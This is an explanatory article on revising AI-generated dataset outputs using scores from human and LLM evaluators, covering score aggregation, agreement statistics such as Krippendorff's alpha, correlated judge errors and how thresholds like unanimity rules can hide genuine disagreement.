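# Revising AI outputs on evaluator feedback: when it improves a dataset and when it hides disagreement

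## How a revision pipeline works and what its scores measure

Developers train and test AI systems on datasets that pair material with answers or labels. People used to write most of these answers and labels by hand. Many teams now have a language model draft them, ask several people or other models to score each draft, and revise the low-scoring drafts before release. This procedure is a *revision pipeline*. An *output* is a text or label that the model produced. An *evaluator* is a person or model that scores outputs, and an *LLM judge* is a large language model used as an evaluator.

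The main attraction of a revision pipeline is that it saves expert time. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) estimated that an expert needs two to four hours to write one reference answer for a business brief about a listed company. Their experts took less than five minutes to compare and criticise three model-written answers.

### From first draft to release

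*QoS-QoE Translation with Large Language Model* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with all the usual stages, built to produce a dataset of findings on how network conditions affect the experience of people watching streamed video. A language model extracted records from 505 research papers. Three LLM judges then gave each record a rating from 0 to 10, a confidence from 1 to 5, and written comments on its problems and how to fix them. Records with an average rating of at least 8 and an average confidence of at least 3 went into the dataset. Those with an average rating of 4 or less were rejected, and the rest were conditionally accepted. A person and an LLM together revised the records that fell short, and the judges scored them again. The released dataset has 1,026 records.

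The 8 in this scheme is the *acceptance threshold*, the lowest combined score at which an output enters the dataset unchanged. The *revision band* is the range of scores below the threshold for which an output gets another attempt. Yu and colleagues repaired even their rejected records, so their band extended down to zero. *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a much coarser rule for machine-written test questions, in which a score of 1 meant discard, 2 meant revise and 3 meant accept.

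A revision loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline that allows up to five rounds per reference answer. Answers needed 2.3 rounds on average, and fewer than 3% reached the limit and were dropped. In a human check of 100 samples, the human judgments matched the pipeline's 92% of the time. That is a good rate, but if it holds across the 28,683 released samples, a person would dispute about 2,300 that the automatic verifier had passed.

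### Revising a text and revising a label

A question that needs a written answer usually has many good ones. In a pilot with 101 finance questions, Ling and colleagues asked professionals to pick the best of three model-written answers, and one answer drew more than 60% of the votes on only 25 questions. A reviser can cut such an answer, reorder it, correct a figure or add a table, and several quite different results may all be improvements.

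Someone revising a label chooses from a short list, and every change overrules whoever chose the old label. If only one label is right, the change either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If two labels are defensible, the change replaces one defensible label with another. Many outputs fall between these cases. Yu and colleagues' records contain free text, but a reader can check most fields against the source paper.

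### What counts as the right answer

The first of three example items is the product of 17 and 24. The second is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", with the question of what can talk. The third is the remark "You're being ridiculous", which evaluators must mark as offensive or not. The last two come from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026).

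The multiplication has a *ground truth*, 408, which is the correct answer whatever the evaluators think. If four out of five evaluators carelessly approve the wrong answer, 398, it becomes the *consensus label*, the one that evaluators settle on by vote, averaging or discussion.

In the bird example, grammar allows both readings, but knowledge of the world favours one. A vote will probably choose "bird", which fairly reflects how most people read the sentence but doesn't record that it is ambiguous. In a fairy tale, the cage might well be the one talking.

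For the third item, Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each label the remark twice. One marks it offensive both times, the other inoffensive both times, and each stands by that choice on later review. Their labels differ because they have different thresholds for offence, not because either made a mistake, and a vote among a larger group would mostly show which threshold was more common. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term *human label variation* for differences that come from reasonable readings or standards and not from mistakes. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both hold.

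Chew and colleagues reanalysed 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error when an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, but about a third lower odds when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. Annotators had departed from the majority and still stood by their labels. The first figure is partly circular because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotation patterns themselves. The study also had only four annotators.

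Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through choices that could have gone differently. In a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the compilers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and later users have taken the labels as fact. This objection seems right about where questions and answer categories come from, but it is less of a problem for the narrower notion of ground truth needed here. Once somebody has fixed the question and the permitted answers, some items, such as the multiplication, have an answer that a whole panel can get wrong.

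### What goes into a score

A simple model treats the score that one evaluator gives one output as a sum of four parts:

*score = quality + shared bias + personal bias + noise*

The pipeline is meant to measure quality. Shared bias is an error that all the evaluators make in the same direction, such as favoring long answers. Personal bias is an error specific to one evaluator, such as scoring more harshly than the rest. Noise is the variation in scores when the same evaluator scores the same output again.

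Say an output deserves a 6 and every evaluator is one point too generous. Personal biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. One evaluator's score then has an expected value of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Averaging *k* evaluators divides that variance by *k*. With 4 evaluators the standard deviation is 0.5, with 25 it is 0.2, and with 100 it is 0.1. The average homes in on 7, and nothing in the hundred scores points to 6. (The arithmetic assumes that personal biases are independent; where evaluators' errors are correlated, the gain from each extra evaluator is smaller.)

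A judge's individual bias can be large. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM judges score answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. One small model's answers averaged 5.99 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.39 from Llama 3.3 70B. With an acceptance threshold of 7, the choice of judge would often determine whether such an answer entered the dataset.

Noise can be large too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, fairly old judge models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from repeated scoring of the same question. Running one judge many times removes this noise but not that judge's personal bias. Reducing that bias requires different judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three different models had 37.0% less bias on average than single judges when rating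 sentiment, and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Averaging three independent, normally distributed biases centred on zero would reduce bias by about 42%. The groups therefore achieved most of the reduction possible from averaging three judges, but nearly two thirds of the bias remained.

Bias that all five judges share is the hardest to detect, because Zhu and colleagues define each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average, and a shared error shifts that average too. Detecting it requires a comparison with something outside the panel. Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same test questions by four OpenAI models and a human expert. On the 18 multiple-choice questions, the expert's mean overall score was 2.22 out of 3. Every model's mean was higher, ranging from 2.28 to 2.82 and averaging 2.57 across the four. A single expert cannot establish the correct score, and this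 one may have been harsh, but there would have been no reason to suspect a gap from the models' scores alone.

The model assumes that each output has one true quality, which does not suit the offensiveness rating. For such items, Chew and colleagues give each annotator their own true value, which is a population value plus a stable personal difference. Averaging shrinks that difference exactly as it shrinks personal bias, so it weakens a careful minority reading as well as the effect of a harsh marker's habits.

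Evaluators also need a definite meaning for "quality". In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how language-technology papers report human evaluation of long generated texts. Only around half included the evaluators' guidelines or justified the dimensions they rated. Without that information, an outside reader cannot tell what a score of 7 measured.

### Measuring agreement

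The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same answer. Its weakness is that evaluators who guess will also agree some of the time. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers mark ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their 20 marks, 14 are zeros and 6 are ones, so two marks drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442 = 0.095. Sixty percent agreement turns out to be barely better than chance. (For numerical scores, alpha can also weight each disagreement by its squared size, so that a 7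 against an 8 counts for much less than a 2 against a 9.)

The correction creates a problem for revision pipelines. In a hypothetical example, two evaluators pass or fail 100 outputs before and after revision. Half the outputs deserve to fail before revision, and hardly any do afterward.

| | Both pass | Both fail | They differ | Agreement | Disagreement expected by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
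| Before revision | 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 50.3% | 0.92 |
| After revision | 95 | 1 | 4 | 96% | 5.8% | 0.32 |

The evaluators disagree as often as before. But when almost every mark is a pass, two marks drawn at random nearly always match, so chance would produce only a few disagreements, and four is a large share of that number. If the evaluators had both passed the one output that they both failed, agreement would still be 96%, but alpha would be about −0.02.

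Real LLM judges can show near-perfect agreement and an alpha of zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict on whether a model's reply was a refusal across six language versions of that reply. On requests for advice in fields such as finance, where refusals were very rare, the judge Command-A agreed with itself 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. On requests about violence and other overt harms, its agreement was lower, at 95.97%, but its alpha was 0.91. Splitting a dataset can cause the same problem. *RedactionBench* (2026), a study of removing sensitive text, reports that alpha broke down within the group of passages that nearly everyone redacts, despite high raw agreement. A team that computes alpha only on its accepted outputs should expect a similar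 result.

Switching to Gwet's AC1, which uses a different baseline for chance, gives a coefficient of 0.96 for the second row of the table. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn against treating AC1 as a simple replacement, because it can be high for evaluators who label independently of each other and of the items. Two evaluators who each failed 3% of outputs at random would score about 0.94. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also point out that agreement does not prove the labels valid. In the score model, for example, a bias that all evaluators share can make them agree.

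### Better, or only more agreed upon

A revision can raise an output's quality, raise the evaluators' agreement about it, or do both, and the pipeline's scores may look the same in each case. Suppose three evaluators give an answer 4, 7 and 7, and the low scorer has noticed a wrong revenue figure. One reviser looks up the figure and corrects it, while another deletes the sentence that contains it. Both versions then score 8, 8 and 8. Each revision has raised the average by two points and removed the disagreement, but the second has also removed a fact that the reader wanted.

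The rule for choosing which draft to keep can make revision look more effective than it is. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that turns experts' public material into instruction files for AI agents, with a loop that criticises and revises each file. The loop's own critique score rose by an average of 0.75 points for one type of file and 1.25 for another. But the loop kept whichever draft had scored best, and in 3 of 16 files the last revision scored below an earlier draft. Under that rule, the final score can never be lower than the first, and some gain would appear even if the revisions did nothing and the critic's scores fluctuated.

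Ling and colleagues had an LLM revise the winning answers to the 50 finance questions on which their first experts had agreed most strongly. It revised each answer twice, once using the experts' written criticisms and once using only their votes. Then 100 new professionals rated the original and both revisions without knowing which was which. The mean rating rose from 6.87 out of 10 for the originals to 7.33 and 7.29 for the two sets of revisions. But more than 70% of raters agreed on the best version for only 7 of the 50 questions, and they were essentially split on 28.

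## Combining several evaluators' scores to choose what to revise

Suppose three evaluators score three outputs from 1 to 5, and the pipeline accepts an output whose combined score is at least 4.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |

All three outputs have a mean of 3, so a pipeline that selects by the mean sends them all for revision. That makes sense for the output with three 3s, because every evaluator found it mediocre and their comments probably point to similar weaknesses. For the output scored 1, 3 and 5, somebody should find out why the scores differ before anyone edits it. The evaluator who gave the 1 may have spotted a false statement, misread the question or applied a stricter standard, and only a false statement calls for a correction to the text.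 The output scored 4, 4 and 1 has a median of 4, so a pipeline that selects by the median accepts it and nobody looks into the 1.

### Mean, median and spread

The mean suits evaluators whose errors are mostly noise, because it uses every score and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Its weakness is that one extreme score can move it a long way. The median limits that influence. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five LLM judges' harm scores. If four judges give an answer 0.1 and one gives it 0.6, the mean doubles to 0.2 while the median stays at 0.1. Two unreliable judges out of five cannot move the median outside the range of the other three scores. (The paper goes further and equates the result with the median of those three, which is only guaranteed if the two unreliable scores lie on opposite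 sides.)

The median can also hide a problem that only a careful minority of judges notices. If two of the five judges notice a dangerous dose and three miss it, the median is a score from one of the three who missed it.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, gives a different reason for using the median. Its judges decide whether an answer meets concrete requirements, so when they give 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. This is a good argument for using the median as a final mark, but a weaker one for using it to choose what to revise, because the mean distinguishes this output from one that all three judges passed, while the median is 1 for both.

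Choosing between the mean and the median often makes little difference to accuracy. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) had five LLM judges score 1,600 news summaries and compared the combined scores with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.521 for the mean, 0.523 for the median and 0.538 for a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores. On 360 dialogue replies, the median did worse than the mean, at 0.643 against 0.672. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a panel of three models that agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage over the mean. The panel was also consistently stricter than human experts, and neither the mean nor the median could have corrected that.

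Neither the mean nor the median reflects disagreement, so a team that wants to treat scores of 3, 3, 3 differently from 1, 3, 5 has to record the spread as well. A wide spread is a reason to look at an output again, but it does not measure quality, since three 1s and three 5s both have zero spread.

The source of the spread also matters. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies variation in repeated scores from a single judge. Its method allocates queries to outputs roughly in proportion to the variance of their scores. If 50 queries are divided between two outputs with score variances of 4 and 1, the first gets 40. The method needed almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. Extra queries would not help when two evaluators disagree consistently, with one reliably giving an answer a 1 and the other a 5.

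### Flags, votes and vetoes

Evaluators who look for a particular fault, such as an invented citation, usually give a yes or no instead of a score, so the team has to decide how many flags should trigger a revision. Suppose 20 outputs in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, and each of five evaluators catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, independently of the others.

| Flags needed | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged |
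|---|---|---|
| One | 20 of 20 | 222 of 980 |
| Two | 19 of 20 | 22 of 980 |
| Three (a majority) | 17 of 20 | 1 of 980 |

Revising an output whenever one evaluator flags it suits faults that could do serious harm, provided someone checks the flagged outputs first. The check matters because more than nine in ten of those 242 outputs have nothing wrong with them, and a reviser who tries to fix them all will probably make some worse. A majority vote suits faults that do little damage and labels that have one right answer, but it misses faults that only a minority of evaluators can see, such as errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise. The table treats evaluators' errors as independent, but LLM judges' errors are not, so requiring two flags may be a worse compromise than it appears here.

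Selecting by the minimum score is the same as acting on any single flag, and also becomes stricter with every evaluator or criterion the team adds. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, met this problem when checking peer reviewers' criticisms of research papers. Under their strict rule, a reviewer's argument holds only if all its premises are true. Their 422 arguments have 1,748 rated premises, about four each. If raters mistakenly reject 5% of true premises, a sound argument with four premises fails 19% of the time. Ryu and colleagues therefore also used a weighted average, in which trivial premises count for less.

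Averaging across criteria has the opposite problem. An output that scores 5 for accuracy, clarity and tone but 1 for safety averages 4, so well-written but dangerous advice passes a threshold of 4. A recent dataset of counselling replies in Bangla averages four criteria, but several health benchmarks use a veto to prevent this problem. In *GAPS* (2025), which tests AI systems on clinical questions, a single critical safety error sets the whole score to zero. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, has failure conditions that override every numerical score.

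One criterion can override the others without letting every evaluator trigger the override alone. *MoveBench* (2026), which covers sports and health coaching, combines three judges' ordinary scores in a weighted sum, but the judges vote separately on safety, and the result of that vote can override the rest. A revision pipeline can likewise combine the evaluators' judgments within each criterion first, using a rule that suits that criterion, and then combine the criteria. If only one evaluator flags a safety problem, the pipeline could send the output to an expert rather than automatically rewrite it.

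### Estimating each evaluator's error rates

A vote gives a careless evaluator as much weight as a careful one. The *Dawid-Skene model*, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each evaluator is from the labels alone. It works in four steps:

1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and count how often each evaluator gave each answer to items of each true label. The result is an error table for every evaluator. Count how common each true label is as well.
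3. For each item, calculate the probability of every possible true label. This means multiplying how common a label is by the chance that each evaluator would then have answered as they did, and scaling the results to add up to 1.
4. Recount the error tables with these probabilities as weights, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers barely change.

Suppose the model estimates that 20% of outputs are faulty. Evaluator A flags 90% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, while B and C each flag 40% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones. The probability that an output is faulty and flagged only by A is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065. The probability that it is sound and flagged only by A is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.026. An output flagged only by A therefore has a probability of 0.065 ÷ (0.065 + 0.026), or about 72%, of being faulty, although a majority vote would accept it by two to one.

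Dawid-Skene suits large batches in which the same few evaluators label many items and differ in skill. With small batches, its error tables become unreliable. Each table has 25 cells on a five-point scale, so with five judges and 50 items, 125 cells must be estimated from only 250 ratings. On all 1,600 of Ahn's summaries, Dawid-Skene reached a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, clearly above the mean's 0.521. With only 50 summaries at a time, averaged over 30 randomly chosen panels, it fell to 0.501, below the mean's 0.510. Ahn's own method, which needs only five parameters per judge on this scale, reached 0.518. Dawid-Skene also does not account for the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the GLAD model when some items are much harder than others.

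A more basic limitation is that, without trusted labels, evaluators are considered reliable when they agree with the others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how this can remove a minority view. Three examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer marks of 1, 7 and 8 because they disagreed on a point the rules left open. A team that chose LLM judges by how closely they matched the examiners' average would tend to reject any judge that shared the low marker's reading. Dawid-Skene weighting has a similar effect because it assumes one true label per item, so an evaluator with a consistent minority reading gets a high estimated error rate.

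Trusted labels reduce the problem when a right answer exists. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the calculation from 400 human annotations rather than a vote. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, kept the labels of a trusted subset fixed throughout the calculation.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

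Dawid-Skene also assumes that evaluators err independently given the true label. If one judge's flag doubles the odds that an output is faulty, two independent flags multiply the odds by four. The model still multiplies by four when the second judge always repeats the first, even though the second flag adds no information. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved that the resulting errors can persist even with an unlimited number of judges. In their construction, every judge is better than chance, but for one of the two true labels the judges sometimes err together. Methods that assume independence treat this agreement as strong evidence and keep making errors, while a rule that models the dependence makes almost none.

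The *effective number of votes* estimates how much information correlation costs:

*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)*

Here *k* is the number of evaluators, and the correlation is between their errors, averaged over all pairs. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Compared with independent errors, correlated errors multiply this variance by 1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation, so the panel is only as precise as a smaller, independent one. The result falls from *k* votes at a correlation of 0 to one vote at a correlation of 1.

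In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

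The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. Other ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, and weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires knowing some of the answers, scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges would almost certainly have been right.

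Kohli's reference label is the majority choice of 100 human annotators, so an error here means disagreeing with the human majority. All nine models did so on 51 pairs. On those pairs, an average of 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer, and on 22 of them no answer had the support of half the annotators. Some of the correlation may therefore come from models sharing a defensible minority reading. This cannot explain all of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a fixed preferred answer.

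Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a smaller loss with ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.206, which made their ten votes equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Three much stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an error correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes.

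A panel can be accurate even when it has few effective votes. On the 400 RewardBench pairs that all the judges answered, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten weaker judges, counting ties as wrong. Strong judges make few errors, but they tend to make them on the same items. The number of effective votes is most useful for deciding how much to trust agreement. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better answers. In up to 28% of draws, the result was significant only if the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent.

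The count also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on three tasks like Kohli's. When they measured how closely the models' spread of answers matched the spread among 100 people, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels per item. For a dataset meant to preserve disagreement, four human labels per item would have been a better choice than all 32 models.

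### Errors that the whole panel shares

If every evaluator approves a wrong output, its average score is high, its scores don't vary and no evaluator flags it. A rule that uses only the scores can't distinguish it from a good output that they all approve.

Reviewing disagreements can still find many errors. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel's vote was wrong on 280 pairs, and its members had disagreed on about 251 of them. But a team that reviewed every disagreement would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and about 29 errors would have stayed in the dataset. Errors shared by all the evaluators can be a much larger part of the total. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports that a three-model panel made 156 wrong pass-or-fail decisions, and that all three models had made the same error in 89 of them (57%).

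Models that get the same question wrong also often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

How often independently trained models all give the same wrong answer varies by subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a panel of such models never did so on 60 competition mathematics problems, which have countless possible wrong answers. The panel did so on 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. Unanimity is therefore much better evidence for a calculated number than for a label from a short list.

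Information from outside the panel can expose some of these errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight model answers agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. An overturned answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that survives, but the test is a weak filter. If 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, and the evidence overturned 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, it would overturn 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones, leaving 120 wrong answers in place.

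### What panels are still good for

These results do not favour relying on one judge. Kohli's best single model clearly beat the panel on two of the three sentence tasks, but a team needs trusted answers to identify the best model, and without them it might pick the worst. A panel also beats asking one model repeatedly. Liu took 12 candidate solutions from one model for each of 30 competition problems. The model's most frequent answer was right on 11 problems, and the candidate answer that a panel of different models favoured was right on 17.

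Using a panel also reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from each of four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In a revision pipeline, a judge from the drafting model's family may therefore be too lenient. However, judges from different developers can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

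It is better to choose panel members by measuring their errors on trusted items. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. This raised the panel's diversity, by their measure, by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, although the replacements ranked only 15th to 32nd individually. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the small accuracy gain may be luck. Hossain and colleagues got uneven results from mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3% on a safety dataset. On RewardBench, the mixed panel reached 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three strongest models.

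In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge's ratings matched the group average better than those of 29 out of 36 people did. But adding people to a small group brought its average much closer to the whole group's, while adding LLM judges helped only modestly.

How people's and models' scores are combined matters as much as the mix of evaluators. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) describes a study in which two people and an LLM each gave job adverts yes-or-no labels, and the majority decided. The LLM's vote affected the result only when the two people disagreed, so it decided the items most likely to be ambiguous.

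Mechanical checks can be the most independent evaluators, within a narrow range. A program that recalculates a total or looks up a citation shares none of a language model's training. Ryu and colleagues had a model rewrite each reviewer's argument as premises and a conclusion, then used a logic solver to test whether the conclusion followed. Every final version passed. The solver could not check whether a rewritten argument still meant what the reviewer had written, and its result depended on a model translating the text into logic correctly. An LLM judge checked the meaning, and human annotators later rated the results 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness.

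Planted outputs of known quality can test a whole panel at once. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its three judges mark the correct solution to each case, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. High marks for either of the last two would show that the judges are all too lenient.

Human reviewers should spend part of their time on disputed outputs and part on a random sample of the rest. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which deals with clinical trial documents, experts reviewed the decisions in which an LLM adjudicator had low confidence and a random selection of others. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to allocate human ratings when a model rates every output, with more going to the kinds of output where the model is worse at predicting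 human ratings. The sample has to be random, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that adjusting the judge's prompt on the same items makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

A random sample of 50 from Kohli's 319 unanimous verdicts would contain four or five errors on average. If only 1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 60% of the time, and a team would need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team can use such a sample to estimate how common shared errors are, but correcting the errors outside it requires a new check on the whole batch.

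## Setting thresholds and seeing what they do to the dataset

After combining its evaluators' scores, a pipeline needs a rule for what happens to each output. The rule can set a quality threshold (a minimum combined score) or an agreement threshold (a minimum number of evaluators who gave the same answer).

### Accept, revise or reject

Quality thresholds often come in pairs, like the 8 for acceptance and the 4 for rejection in the streaming-video pipeline. The upper threshold determines how many weak outputs enter the dataset and how many sound ones go back for unnecessary revision. The lower one determines how many outputs the team discards.

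Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are sound and deserve an 8, and the other 200 are weak and deserve a 6. Their combined scores vary around those values with a standard deviation of 1.

| Accept at | Weak outputs accepted | Sound outputs sent back |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 62 of 200 | 53 of 800 |
| 7 | 32 of 200 | 127 of 800 |
| 7.5 | 13 of 200 | 247 of 800 |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 7.5 sends another 19 weak outputs and another 120 sound ones back for revision. Whether this improves the dataset depends on the reviser. A reviser that repairs half of the weak outputs and damages a tenth of the sound ones would fix about 9 and spoil about 12, so the stricter threshold would leave the dataset slightly worse.

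Rejecting every output that scores below 5 would remove 32 weak outputs and 1 sound one. Raising the threshold to 6 would remove 100 weak outputs and 18 sound ones. Rejection makes sense when repairing a draft takes more work than writing a new one. But if weak drafts cluster on hard questions and nobody writes new drafts for those questions, rejection also makes the dataset easier.

Less noisy scores improve both columns of the table. Averaging the scores of four evaluators with independent errors, instead of using one evaluator, would halve the standard deviation, and a threshold of 7 would then accept 5 weak outputs and send back 18 sound ones. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the evaluators share. If every evaluator scores a point too high, a threshold of 7 works like a threshold of 6 and accepts half of the weak outputs. A team should therefore set its thresholds on a sample of outputs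 whose quality it has checked, because the quality that earns an 8 depends on the evaluators.

### What a unanimity rule keeps

Agreement thresholds have a drawback that is harder to see. Suppose three raters each label 1,000 yes-or-no items, of which 800 are clear and 200 are contested. On clear items, each rater independently gives the right answer 95% of the time. On contested items, each rater is equally likely to answer yes or no. Two raters then agree on 90.5% of the clear items (0.95² + 0.05²) and 50% of the contested ones, or 82% overall. The team keeps only the items on which all three raters agree.

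| | All items | Unanimous items |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 686 |
| Contested | 200 | 50 |
| Contested share | 20% | 7% |
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 100% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, if yes and no are equally common | 0.65 | 1 |

All three raters answer correctly on a clear item with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. On a contested item, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers are unanimous, so a quarter of those items remain in the dataset.

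The rule guarantees the perfect agreement in the last column, so even a dataset labelled entirely by coin tosses would reach 100%.

The 50 contested survivors got unanimous labels by chance, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes them from the 686 clear items. Three new raters would agree unanimously on only about 12 of them, and would choose the opposite label on half of those. If the dataset is used as a test, a model that answers every clear item correctly will match only about half of the contested items' labels, so it will score around 97%.

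A majority vote over all 1,000 items would mislabel about 6 of the clear ones. The unanimity rule removes almost all of those errors, but the team has to drop 114 clear items to do it, 108 of which had the right majority label.

### Middle ratings go first

Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, used a rule of this kind on subject lines for emails to a counselling service. Eleven language models each wrote a line of up to six words for 23 emails. Five counselling professionals and four OpenAI models then sorted the 253 lines into Good, Fair and Poor. Alpha for the full set was below 0.667, a conventional minimum for reliable data, so Steigerwald and Albrecht raised the required level of agreement until alpha passed it. Alpha reached 0.70 when at least six of the nine assessors had to agree, which left 137 lines.

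| Rating | All 253 lines | The 137 lines kept |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 794 (35%) | 457 (37%) |
| Fair | 812 (36%) | 352 (29%) |
| Poor | 671 (29%) | 424 (34%) |

Fair went from the most common rating to the least common. Lines that deserve a Fair reach agreement less often because an evaluator might rate them Good or Poor instead, while lines at either end of the scale have only one neighbouring rating.

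Requiring six of nine assessors to agree is also a weaker test than it sounds. If a line falls between Good and Fair, and each assessor independently picks one of the two at random, at least six will agree 51% of the time. Some of the 137 surviving lines are probably borderline cases that reached six votes by chance. And since the search stopped at the first threshold that gave an acceptable alpha, the 0.70 reflects the choice of threshold at least as much as the assessors' agreement.

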